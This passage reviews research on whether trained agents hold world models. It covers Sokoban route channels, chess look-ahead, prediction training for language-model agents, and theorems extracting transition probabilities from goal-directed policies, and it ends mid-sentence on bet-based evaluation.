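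Another set of levels connects the routes to thinking time. A box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor. The agent solved none of these 200 levels when it moved at once, but most after waiting. Bush and colleagues then skipped the waiting and wrote in one arrow showing the agent stepping into the corridor. This edit was highly successful in the second layer. Waiting could help for many reasons, and behaviour alone couldn't have shown which one applied. But if adding one missing piece of a route has the same effect, the agent probably uses the time to complete the route.

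These levels were handmade, and the effects were weaker on standard hard levels. There, Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing a box's direction changed the agent's action as intended 49 per cent of the time, or 82 per cent if they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success with any of them. Editing the agent's own direction worked only 7 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent with all three alternatives. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

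### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one value per square. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold routes. A high value for a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. When the researchers wiped the memory of these 59 channels at each step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, whereas wiping 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

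Suppose a box has a target some way to its right. The network first raises the "box right" values next to the box and next to the target. Its connections then copy this activity along the row, extending one chain forwards from the box and another backwards from the target until they meet. Other connections let a chain turn a corner. Walls produce negative values. When a chain runs into a wall, the same connections copy these values back along it, which erases the dead end. If two routes leave the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the suppressing connections, both routes stayed active. They found the main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting weights, though they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

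The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in the sense of generating several plans, scoring them and choosing the best. The later work shows that routes do compete, and that short ones tend to win because they connect first, not because they are scored on length. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Training had penalised the agent for every step, so the values inside the network differ from the reward it learned from. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore present the agent as a harmless example of a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

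Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to new Sokoban agents. A two-layer network began with less complete routes than a four-layer one, but caught up over the next few moves and played almost equally well. One would expect this if the agents keep building their routes while they walk.

### Does the probe supply the plan?

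A probe can detect only the features its designers choose to look for. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the agent's actual later moves, which always form connected routes, so connected chains of arrows are less surprising. However, each probe read one square at a time and couldn't join the arrows up. The route channels answer the objection better because anyone can read them without a probe. They also showed that the probes were imperfect, having put weight on channels that only correlated with the route. Direct edits to the route channels changed the agent's own direction 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for edits made with the probe.

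Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the 2025 results. The best system recovered 76 per cent of the findings, though it missed the growth of routes from both ends. The other systems recovered 6 to 19 per cent, apparently because early on they had chosen unsuitable things to probe for, so a failure to decode a plan is poor evidence that a network has none. Some of the underlying language models may have been trained on the original paper, but the weaker systems ran on the same models, so this alone would not explain the gap.

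### The rules of Sokoban or a routine for solving it

A world model in the strict sense would give the next board for any board and any action. The network's weights contain part of such a model. The connections that extend a route encode that a push moves a box one square, and the negative values encode that walls stop the box. The weights model these rules implicitly, whereas the routes are explicit predictions, because other parts of the network use them to choose the next move. The agent's choices are therefore model-based, even though its training was model-free.

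But the network encodes the rules together with the search. A high "box right" value means that the push is both possible and worth making, and none of these experiments shows that the network can predict the result of a push that isn't worth making. The search also has limits that the rules don't. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards in 2024, and it failed on simple zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 squares across, however much time it had. In the later study, they strengthened the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, and the agent solved a level 40 squares across. Pushing works the same way on a board of any size, so the network probably failed because it couldn't keep long routes active.

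Changing the goal would be a good test of whether the agent has a reusable model of pushing. If it had to keep boxes off the targets, such a model would still apply, but the connections that start a route at every target would hinder it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Goldie, Richens and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that learn values for a rich enough set of rewards implicitly encode an accurate world model, but the Sokoban agent learned from only one reward.

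### Having a prediction without using it

A chess network can look ahead correctly and then play a different move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy, and the network's choice depended on this information. Unlike the Sokoban agent, the chess network had learned by imitating the results of a search.

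Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then read off the move the network would have made if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, but most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers favoured safer play. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the network hadn't looked ahead.

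The opposite mistake is to credit a network with predictions because it responds to relevant features of its surroundings. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed single features of scenes in the survival game Crafter and recorded a model-free agent's estimates of future reward. The agent had learned to distinguish a diamond that was merely present from one it could collect, which usually takes a pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the agent has a world model. But it could have learned, without predicting what happens next, that a diamond plus a pickaxe is worth more than a diamond alone.

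### An audit of prediction training

Some developers now train language-model agents to predict what they will observe after each action, hoping that better predictions will lead to better actions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training works for that reason. Their experiments used the small language model Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

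The researchers rewarded one version of the model when its prediction resembled the true next observation. For a second version, they replaced that observation with a real one from another moment, so the model learned false consequences. They rewarded a third at random, as if by a coin flip. The table shows results for prompts that listed the permitted actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
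|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin flips | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Learning false consequences halved the accuracy of the predictions but barely affected the success rate. Che and colleagues also compared the first two versions at 710 fixed decision points. Their predictions of what would happen next differed widely, but after reasoning the two versions tended to choose similar actions. When the prompt didn't list the permitted actions, the version trained on true observations solved the fewest tasks within 64 attempts, at 53 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for mismatched observations and 74 per cent for coin flips.

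The untrained model repeated itself in a quarter of its steps and produced no valid action in 63 per cent of them. After each of the three kinds of training, repetition fell to about 2 or 3 per cent of steps, and steps with no valid action fell to between 14 and 20 per cent. The trained models also weighed alternatives more often. Much of the improvement may therefore come from greater general competence rather than better knowledge of the household.

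The true observations did help a little, mainly with success at the first attempt. The audit tested only small models, which could act without using a prediction, so it doesn't show that accurate predictions are useless to an agent that plans with them. Che and colleagues cite a study of Rubik's cubes in which models that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training. The audit shows that an agent can improve after learning to predict its environment even when the predictions don't cause the improvement.

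## The theorem that agents competent at many goals encode their environment

The Sokoban agent learned to pursue a single goal, and researchers had to look inside its network to find out whether it planned. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals that take many steps, we can infer how its environment works from its choices alone, whatever the agent's design or training.

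The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. Passive walkers and cricket robots support this view for single skills. Richens and colleagues asked whether it could also hold for an agent that can pursue almost any goal it is given. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and a policy to find the goal. Richens and colleagues instead use the goals and the policy to find the model.

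### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state in full. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other, though it may need many attempts. Sokoban does not meet this last condition, because once a box is in a corner, the player cannot move it out.

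Suppose a robot works in a building with a stiff door. When it pushes the door from outside, it ends up inside with probability P = 0.3 and otherwise stays where it is. P is one of the building's transition probabilities. In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error of each. Someone with this model could simulate the building step by step under any policy. This definition is stricter than one that requires only a record of the present state, such as Othello-GPT's record of the board.

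Goals consist of subgoals, each of which requires the agent to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals in a sequence is its depth, n. For example, "eventually push the door from outside, be inside at the next step, and eventually reach the charger" has a depth of 3. If the robot's first push fails, it fails the whole goal, because it had to be inside at the next step. A goal can also combine alternative sequences, as in "get inside or find the caretaker", and its depth is then that of the longest sequence.

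The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Its failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its success rate can fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 30 per cent of the time.

As stated, the theorem requires competence at every goal up to depth n. Cifuentes (2026), who extends the theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Even a world with two states and two actions has 48 possible subgoals and 2,304 sequences of two subgoals. Those sequences can be combined as alternatives in 2 to the power of 2,304 ways, though many of the combinations are equivalent. The proof uses very few of them.

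### The error bound

Under these conditions, the policy determines an estimate of each transition probability P, and

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the door, the error with a perfect agent at depth 10 is at most 0.216, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.52. At depth 100, the limit is 0.065. An agent that falls well short of perfect can still tell us a lot, since with δ = 0.5 the limit at depth 100 is 0.092. With δ = 0.9, an agent would have to keep to that failure rate up to depth 991 to match the perfect agent's limit of 0.065 at depth 100.

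The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. If the door trapped the robot's arm once in every hundred pushes, the limit on the error for a perfect agent at depth 100 would be 0.014, larger than the probability itself. The estimate could then be zero, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee that the agent had registered the danger.

### How choices reveal a probability

To estimate P, a questioner gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Both require it to push the door N times from outside, going back out after each success. The first way requires at most k pushes to succeed, and the second requires more than k. The robot must start with a different action for each, such as flashing a light for the first and sounding a horn for the second, so its first action shows which it has chosen.

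The goal has no time limit and the robot can always get back to the door eventually, so its best chance with either option depends only on P. The number of successes follows the binomial distribution:

chance of exactly r successes = [N! / (r!(N − r)!)] × Pʳ(1 − P)ᴺ⁻ʳ.

With ten tries and P = 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
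| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | At most 4 |

A perfect agent sounds the horn at k = 2 and flashes the light at k = 3. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives an estimate of 0.3. The agent would switch at k = 3 for any P between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the estimate is exact here only by luck. More tries would narrow that range.

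A goal with N tries has a depth of 2N + 1, because each try uses two subgoals, one for pushing the door and one for ending up on the required side of it, and the first action adds another. Ten tries therefore give a depth of 21, at which the theorem's limit on the error is 0.145. The error for the perfect agent is smaller than this because the proof relies on a loose inequality that holds in every case. For long goals and nearly perfect agents, Richens and colleagues also derive a finer estimate, in which the error is roughly the sum of a term proportional to 1/n and a term proportional to δ/√n.

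An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place. If δ is 0.5, it can choose the worse option as long as that option's chance is at least half the better one's. In the table, this permits either choice at k = 2 and k = 3, but only the better one at k = 1 and k = 4. The first switch could therefore come at k = 2, 3 or 4, giving estimates of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

The questioner can find a perfect agent's switch with at most four questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of k. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces the whole world model. The proof requires competence at only about N goals of this kind for each transition.

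### Goals that end after one step

The method fails for agents with only immediate goals, called myopic agents by Richens and colleagues. A myopic agent has to reach one of a set of target states in a single step, so it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If the robot pushes the door instead of ramming it, the questioner learns only that pushing is at least as likely to work as ramming. The two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.03 and 0.02.

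Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy sets no limit on any single transition probability, although it does reveal which actions are better than others. They consider an environment in which every action has the same effects. All actions are then equally good whatever the transition probabilities are, so every myopic policy is compatible with every value of those probabilities.

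Longer goals are more informative because both options depend on the same probability, P. If a perfect agent chooses "at most 3" out of ten, P must be below about 0.36, a fixed number that the questioner can calculate. A myopic agent only compares one unknown probability with another.

The theorem therefore implies much less about a single skill than about general competence. A cricket robot only has to reach the song, and an outfielder's catching, taken by itself, serves only one goal. Neither case involves the choices that would reveal a full set of transition probabilities, so the theorem is compatible with constant-bearing rules and four-neuron controllers.

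### A test on agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For each amount of training, the researchers trained 10 agents on different random data and averaged the results.

They used a simpler procedure with weaker guarantees, which compares runs of successes with runs of failures. At the door, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. The chance of two successes in a row is 0.09, and of three, 0.027. A perfect agent therefore prefers two successes to ten failures, and ten failures to three successes. The procedure takes the midpoint, two and a half successes, and finds the value of P that would make it as likely as ten failures, 0.276.

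The table shows the average error of the extracted probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

However much training they had, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's condition for any useful value of δ. The extraction still worked fairly well. As training let the agents handle longer goals with a low average failure rate, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem's formula.

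A slightly wrong belief can produce a very bad choice in a test like this. Suppose the robot believes that P is 0.35 and has to choose between 40 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row. It chooses the successes, although they are actually only about four millionths as likely as the failures. Both outcomes are so unlikely that the mistake is little evidence of how competent the robot is at ordinary tasks. A low average failure rate may therefore be a better measure of competence than the worst case, though the proof covers only the worst case.

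The agents were also model-based. According to the paper's appendix, each learned a model of the environment from its random steps and planned with it. When an agent had to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, it used its own estimate of P to work out which was more likely. The extraction procedure used only these choices, but a stored model had produced them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the researchers knew was there, even from an imperfect agent. It provides no evidence about whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

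For agents trained for 500 steps, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 barely improved the estimates, probably because the procedure had already recovered the agents' internal models, and those models were inaccurate. Training the agents for longer helped far more. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. A frequency based on 100 tries typically differs from a true probability of 0.2 by about 0.03, which is close to the error of the extracted models.

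The theorem concerns the environment's real dynamics, which Richens and colleagues distinguish from the agent's beliefs about them. They also show that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal under its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. Other researchers have trained agents to pursue unfamiliar goals written in the same logical language, and Richens and colleagues suggest applying the procedure to these agents. A model-free agent of this kind would be a much better test than the planners in the experiment.

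### Encoding a model and using one

The paper appears in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). Its title later changed from "need" to "contain", which is closer to what the proof establishes. A poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues condenses the result to "Agents = World models" and "No model-free path to AGI". Richens and colleagues write that the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

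Despite the phrase "no model-free path", the theorem allows model-free training to produce a very general agent, but it implies that the resulting policy would encode the transition probabilities. The agent could also choose its actions in a model-free way. Suppose the robot practises each of the ten choices at the door, from k = 0 to k = 9, thousands of times, and remembers which option succeeded more often. It will switch at k = 3, just as a planner would. Together, its ten learned preferences encode a P of about 0.3, but the robot never predicts where a push will lead.

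An agent can practise every choice separately only when there are few of them. An agent that had to pursue any goal of even moderate depth could never practise them all, so it would have to reuse what it had learned, and transition probabilities are a compact way to store it. This is a good reason to expect very general agents to have explicit models, but it depends on how much learning and storage an agent needs, and neither appears in the theorem.

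The same example weakens Richens and colleagues' suggestion about how AI systems acquire unexpected abilities. They propose that agents trained on simple tasks may have to learn a world model, which could then help them with tasks they have never practised. The policy would contain enough information for this in principle, but the robot with ten learned preferences would be no better at a new task, because nothing in it can turn those preferences into a prediction.

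### Who does the computing?

One could object that the world model is the questioner's work. The robot only flashes a light or sounds a horn. The questioner designs the goals, notes where the robot's choices change and calculates 0.3 from them. Similarly, a shopkeeper can weigh a parcel by comparing it with known weights on a balance, but it would be strange to claim that the balance contains a model of the parcel.

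But the balance works only while the parcel is on it, whereas the robot has to choose before it pushes the door even once. The information about P therefore can't be coming from the door at that moment. It can't be coming from the questioner either, because the goals and the arithmetic are the same whether P is 0.3 or 0.8. Only the robot's policy varies, so the information must already be in the robot.

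This makes the result stronger than what an observer could infer from the orders of the boat's simplest autopilot, which reflected the current only after the current had pushed the boat off its line. The extraction procedure also can't itself have learned the model, because, unlike most probes, it is never given a correct answer.

The result is also stronger than the good regulator theorem, under which a regulator that always did the same thing could count as a model. A robot that always flashed its light, whatever the question, would do very badly at k = 0, where "at most 0" succeeds 3 per cent of the time and "more than 0" 97 per cent.

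The reply to the objection shows that the policy contains the information, but not in what form. A telephone directory sorted by surname contains the information needed to find who has a given number, though a reader might have to go through the whole book. Similarly, a policy can determine every transition probability even if no part of the agent can look one up. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the agent has an implicit model. Evidence for an explicit model has to come from examining the agent's internals, as it did for the Sokoban network's routes.

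Because a sufficiently competent agent's policy determines a world model, training such an agent requires at least as much information about the environment as the model contains, however the agent stores it. Richens and colleagues conclude that in a domain too complex or unpredictable to model accurately, no agent can guarantee success at long goals, and an agent will have to keep learning as it goes. It may still do well at particular tasks there by using rules of thumb.

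The procedure can also miss a model, because an agent that knows its environment accurately may still plan badly, and its choices would then give poor estimates. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might succeed in such a case. The chess network showed a similar gap between knowledge and choice.

### How much competence is realistic

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* to the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. Real agents are better at some goals than others, and the goal they handle worst determines δ for the whole environment. An agent that shops online has to get the login and checkout form right, but may never need to know how the rest of the site works. Its ignorance of an irrelevant page could make the theorem's guarantee useless, even if it completed every purchase.

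Lu and colleagues also prove that a large class of agents cannot be uniformly competent. If a deterministic agent bases its actions only on the present state and the goal, and is less than perfect, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which it does worse than δ allows. The robot that believed P to be 0.35 shows why this is plausible, since even a small error can lead to a disastrous choice when a goal is long enough.

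This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to goals up to a fixed depth, but it weakens one of the theorem's most striking consequences. Richens and colleagues point out that with any δ below 1, even one close to 1, the extracted model becomes as accurate as one likes if n is large enough. An imperfect agent of the kind Lu and colleagues describe can't keep the same δ as n grows without limit, so the theorem can guarantee only limited accuracy for the model extracted from it.

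The objection is weaker against the proof itself, which deals with one transition at a time. Someone interested only in the login step could test the shopping agent only on goals that involve logging in. Lu and colleagues similarly give guarantees only for the transitions that an agent handles well.

Richens and colleagues hope that extracted models will improve safety by letting people check a capable agent's plans, including in environments that people don't understand well. They add that this would first require extraction methods that work at a larger scale. The test environment had 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. A house with 30 light switches has more than a billion states, which gives more than a billion billion combinations of state and outcome for each action. A questioner could leave out the obviously impossible combinations, but would still need to know which states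 to ask about. The agent would also have to pursue each test goal as competently as its ordinary ones, because the error bound depends on how well it does in the test.

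## What a policy reveals under other assumptions

The extraction theorem assumes an agent that pursues many goals, always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the whole state of its environment. It also assumes someone who can choose the agent's goals. Few real systems meet all these conditions, so several researchers have worked out what a policy still reveals when some of the conditions do not hold.

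### A single goal

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a policy that is optimal for just one goal. The goal is a reward that depends only on the state and differs between at least two states, and the agent maximises its total or average over time. The policy is a table that gives one action for each state. An outsider starts with no knowledge of the environment and treats every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then gives the outsider exactly

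n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The proof relies on a symmetry. Two policies might differ only in whether the robot pushes the stiff door or rams it. For every building where the pushing policy is best, there is a twin building where pushing and ramming that door have swapped effects, so the ramming policy is best. The outsider considers the twins equally likely, so the two policies are equally likely to be best. Similar swaps connect any two of the mⁿ possible policies, so all of them are equally likely to be best, and exact ties have zero probability. Learning which policy is best therefore gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

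Richens and colleagues used a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions. An environment of that size has about 95 trillion possible policies, so knowing which one is best gives 46 bits of information. It also has 100 combinations of state and action, each with 20 transition probabilities. Those 20 must add up to 1, so only 19 of them are free, which makes 1,900 free probabilities in all. Storing even one bit for each would take 1,900 bits.

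The 46 bits consist of comparisons between actions. Suppose a smaller building has only two states, outside and inside, and the reward is for being inside. The best policy shows whether pushing or ramming is more likely to get the robot in. If it is pushing, the outsider's average estimate of the probability that pushing works rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the true value could still be 0.03. The formula also holds for a policy that looks one step ahead, provided the agent might start in any state. This doesn't contradict the proof that a myopic agent's choices set no limit on any single transition probability, because knowing which of two probabilities is larger doesn't limit either one.

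Writing the policy down as a list of 20 choices from five actions also takes 46 bits, so no policy of this kind could carry more. It could carry less if the outsider already knew something. For example, someone who already knew the best action in 15 of the 20 states would learn at most 11.6 bits from the policy. The 46-bit result extends to other starting beliefs only if relabelling the actions doesn't change those beliefs.

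The result does not show how an agent stores the information. If pushing were the best action in every state, a robot whose only reflex was to push would carry all 46 bits, because some other policy would be best in almost every other environment. Such a robot would have an implicit model only in a very weak sense.

Many useful agents can achieve several goals but not every goal. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents that can carry out intentions described in language, whatever the task, must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions relevant to those intentions. In tabletop robotics tasks, planning with partial models required searching fewer options and achieved more reward than planning with full models.

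### Random choices

An agent that sometimes chooses at random could obscure the switch that the questioner looks for. Cifuentes shows that the extraction still works if the failure rate is below one half. The questioner now looks for the point where the robot's more frequent choice changes. At a failure rate of one half, the method no longer works. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k successes" and "more than k" succeeds half the time. This is at least half as often as a perfect agent could succeed, so the robot meets the requirement even though its choices reveal nothing.

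The table shows the limits on the error for the door, where the true probability is 0.3, when each goal involves 50 pushes.

| Failure rate | Agent with fixed choices | Agent that may choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.106 |
| 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.124 |
| 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.167 |
| 0.49 | 0.091 | 0.254 |

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals at which the agent must be competent. For agents with fixed choices, goals with no more than two alternatives are enough, such as "a run of successes or a run of failures". In the world with two states and two actions, this cuts the combinations of two-subgoal sequences from 2 to the power of 2,304 to about 2.7 million. The limit on the error also shrinks faster as the goals get longer. But the new goals are hard to achieve. The probability of a hundred failed pushes in a row is about 3 in 10 million billion, so nobody could measure competence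 at such a goal by watching the robot attempt it.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows random choices and requires only a low average failure rate over the test questions. This partly answers the objection that real agents always fail badly at some goals. Under these assumptions, though, longer goals can't remove all the uncertainty, because the guaranteed limit on the average error never drops below the average failure rate, however many pushes each question involves.

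### Hidden states

A robot with poor sensors might not know whether it is inside or outside. Cifuentes proves that the extraction still works, even if every state looks the same to the robot. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test goals have no time limit. After its first action, the robot can wander at random and will eventually push the door the required number of times. To choose the right first action, it needs to know only how likely a push is to succeed. It may never find out that it has achieved the goal. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive and could fail if slowness were penalised. If the goals were about what the robot observes and everything looked the same, an optimal robot wouldn't need to know anything about the building.

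In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of the agent's future observations rather than of the hidden states. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. The right action then depends on everything the agent has seen, so to ask twice about the same situation, a questioner has to recreate its history. Resetting the environment makes this possible but slow. A history of ten observations, each with two equally likely values, recurs about once in 1,024 attempts. Goyal and Yadav show that the questioner can instead accept histories that leave the agent with nearly the same beliefs, which adds little error and needs exponentially fewer attempts.

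Nayebi's result for hidden states concerns memory. Suppose the robot heard a click earlier if someone locked the door, but the door now looks the same either way. A push works 90 per cent of the time on an unlocked door and 10 per cent of the time on a locked one, and the robot has to bet on whether a push will work. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must bet the same way after both. Whichever way it bets, its average success is then 50 per cent, which is 44 per cent below the possible 90. A robot that does much better must have kept some trace of the click.

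This conclusion is about what the agent remembers, which the original theorem doesn't cover. The model is still only implicit, since a single stored mark meaning "bet against the door" would be enough.

### New environments instead of new goals

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent whose goal stays the same while its environment changes. The agent is told about each change and has to act well without practising first. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, meaning a record of which variables influence which others and how strongly.

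Their worked example has two variables, each with two values. They could be an alarm, which is on or off, and a door, which is locked or unlocked. The alarm is on half the nights. The door is locked on 80 per cent of the nights when the alarm is on and 20 per cent of the nights when it is off. In one building this happens because switching on the alarm tends to lock the door, and in another because locking the door tends to switch on the alarm. Records of ordinary nights look the same in both buildings.

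A robot should carry a heavy key only if the chance of a locked door is above a third. In each of two buildings, the caretaker switches off the alarm by hand. In the first, this lowers the chance of a locked door to 20 per cent, so the robot should leave the key behind. In the second, it has no effect on the door, so the chance stays at 50 per cent and the robot should take the key. The robot can choose correctly in both buildings only if it has information about the direction of cause and effect between the alarm and the lock.

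A questioner can recover the numbers from the robot's choices. In the first building, the questioner tells the robot that the caretaker will switch off the alarm with probability q, and otherwise will lock the door by hand. The chance of a locked door is then

0.2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q.

This falls to a third when q is 0.83, so a perfect robot then stops carrying the key. The questioner knows what the key is worth and can work back from 0.83 to the 20 per cent. Similar questions about switching the alarm on give 80 per cent, and the difference shows that the alarm affects the door.

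A robot could be competent at many goals in an unchanged building without having this knowledge. Suppose the alarm and the door both settle into new positions each evening, and the robot can't operate either. The transition probabilities are then the same in both buildings, so even a policy that encodes them perfectly can't reveal which building the robot is in. Nayebi makes the general point that transition probabilities describe how an action changes the whole state, but don't necessarily identify causal links between parts of the state at the same moment. If the robot could switch the alarm, the transition probabilities for that action would reveal the link.

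A policy that is robust to changes also reveals more. Richens and Everitt show that someone with the causal model can work out the best policy for any other reward that depends on the same variables. But Nayebi points out that even knowing exactly what each action would do doesn't settle counterfactuals, such as whether ramming a door would have opened it on an occasion when pushing failed.

The causal theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has only small errors, but it may lack weak causal links. The proof also applies only to tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as diagnosing a patient from symptoms or carrying a key. This excludes steering a boat, but Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such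 tasks, since the condition mainly simplifies the proof.

### Only the record of interaction

An observer often has only a record of what an agent saw and did, and can't ask questions or change anything. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations from any sequence of actions. An agent model predicts actions from any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts only the observations and actions that this agent and this environment produce together.

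A full model of the environment can need far more states than a joint model of the agent and its environment. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. On each turn, the agent either shakes the cup or leaves it alone, then gets a glimpse of the coin that is correct 80 per cent of the time. If the agent leaves the cup alone and keeps seeing heads, the probability of heads rises from 0.8 to 0.94, then 0.985, and continues towards 1 without reaching it. A full environment model needs a separate state for each of these infinitely many probabilities. If the agent is instead a simple controller that leaves the cup alone once or twice after each shake and then shakes it again, the joint model has only five states in the version that Baltieri and colleagues analyse.

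Baltieri and colleagues then define a support-restricted environment model, which predicts observations only for actions that the agent might take at that point. Here it has six states, five ordinary ones and one that marks any other action as outside its range. They prove that the joint model always determines the restricted model completely, but it doesn't determine the full one. If a hidden mechanism turned the coin over whenever someone left the cup alone for three turns in a row, the controller would never trigger it, and even an endless record would look the same as it would without the mechanism.

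Researchers who study standing balance avoid a related problem by disturbing the feedback loop. Asking how an agent would pursue hypothetical goals can also reveal more than its recorded behaviour does, provided that the agent is competent at them. Without such disturbances or questions, a small and accurate model inside a trained network may describe only how the network usually interacts with its environment. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes predicted well under usual conditions but failed after a few forced detours.

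### Does success require an agent-like structure?

Harwood and colleagues present their calculation as a step towards solving one part of the agent-like structure problem. The problem is whether a system that reliably achieves goals must be built like an agent, with a model of its world, a representation of its goals and a process that uses both to choose actions.

The obvious counterexample is a table of learned preferences, like the robot's ten at the door, but big enough to cover every goal. Any theorem that rules it out will need to limit the system's size or how much it can learn by practice. The 20-state environment gives a rough idea of when size starts to matter. A table for one goal takes 46 bits. A model that stores each of the 1,900 probabilities to seven binary digits takes 13,300 bits, as much as separate tables for about 286 goals. With many more goals than that, the model is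 smaller than the tables, even after adding a planning program that works for all of them. This comparison ignores goals that share parts of their solutions, which would let a compressed set of tables stay smaller than the model for a larger number of goals.

Nayebi derives some further internal structure from success at particular sets of tasks. For example, if the right bet depends on which of several regimes is in force, a successful agent's memory must track the regime whenever it matters. If two agents succeed on the same questions and their memories hold only what those questions require, their memories must match one to one. For tasks that fall into separate groups, Nayebi also derives "informational modularity", which means that the memory preserves the distinctions each group needs. The agent need not have a separate part for each group. None of these results shows that an agent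 represents its goals or searches through plans. One network trained on Sokoban did learn to plan, but nobody has proved that a network of limited size must plan to succeed.

### What an evaluator could check

Nayebi suggests a test that might work on current AI agents. For example, evaluators could put an agent that maintains a company's servers in a copy of the system that they can reset. Before the agent runs a command, they would offer it a choice between two bets. One pays if the command restores the service, and the other is a lottery that pays with a known probability. An agent that prefers the bet on the command to a 25 per cent lottery, but not to a 35 per cent one, reveals that it puts the command's chance of success at about 30 per cent. A single bet at even odds would show only that the estimate was below a half.

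The accuracy depends on how well the agent bets. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of r,

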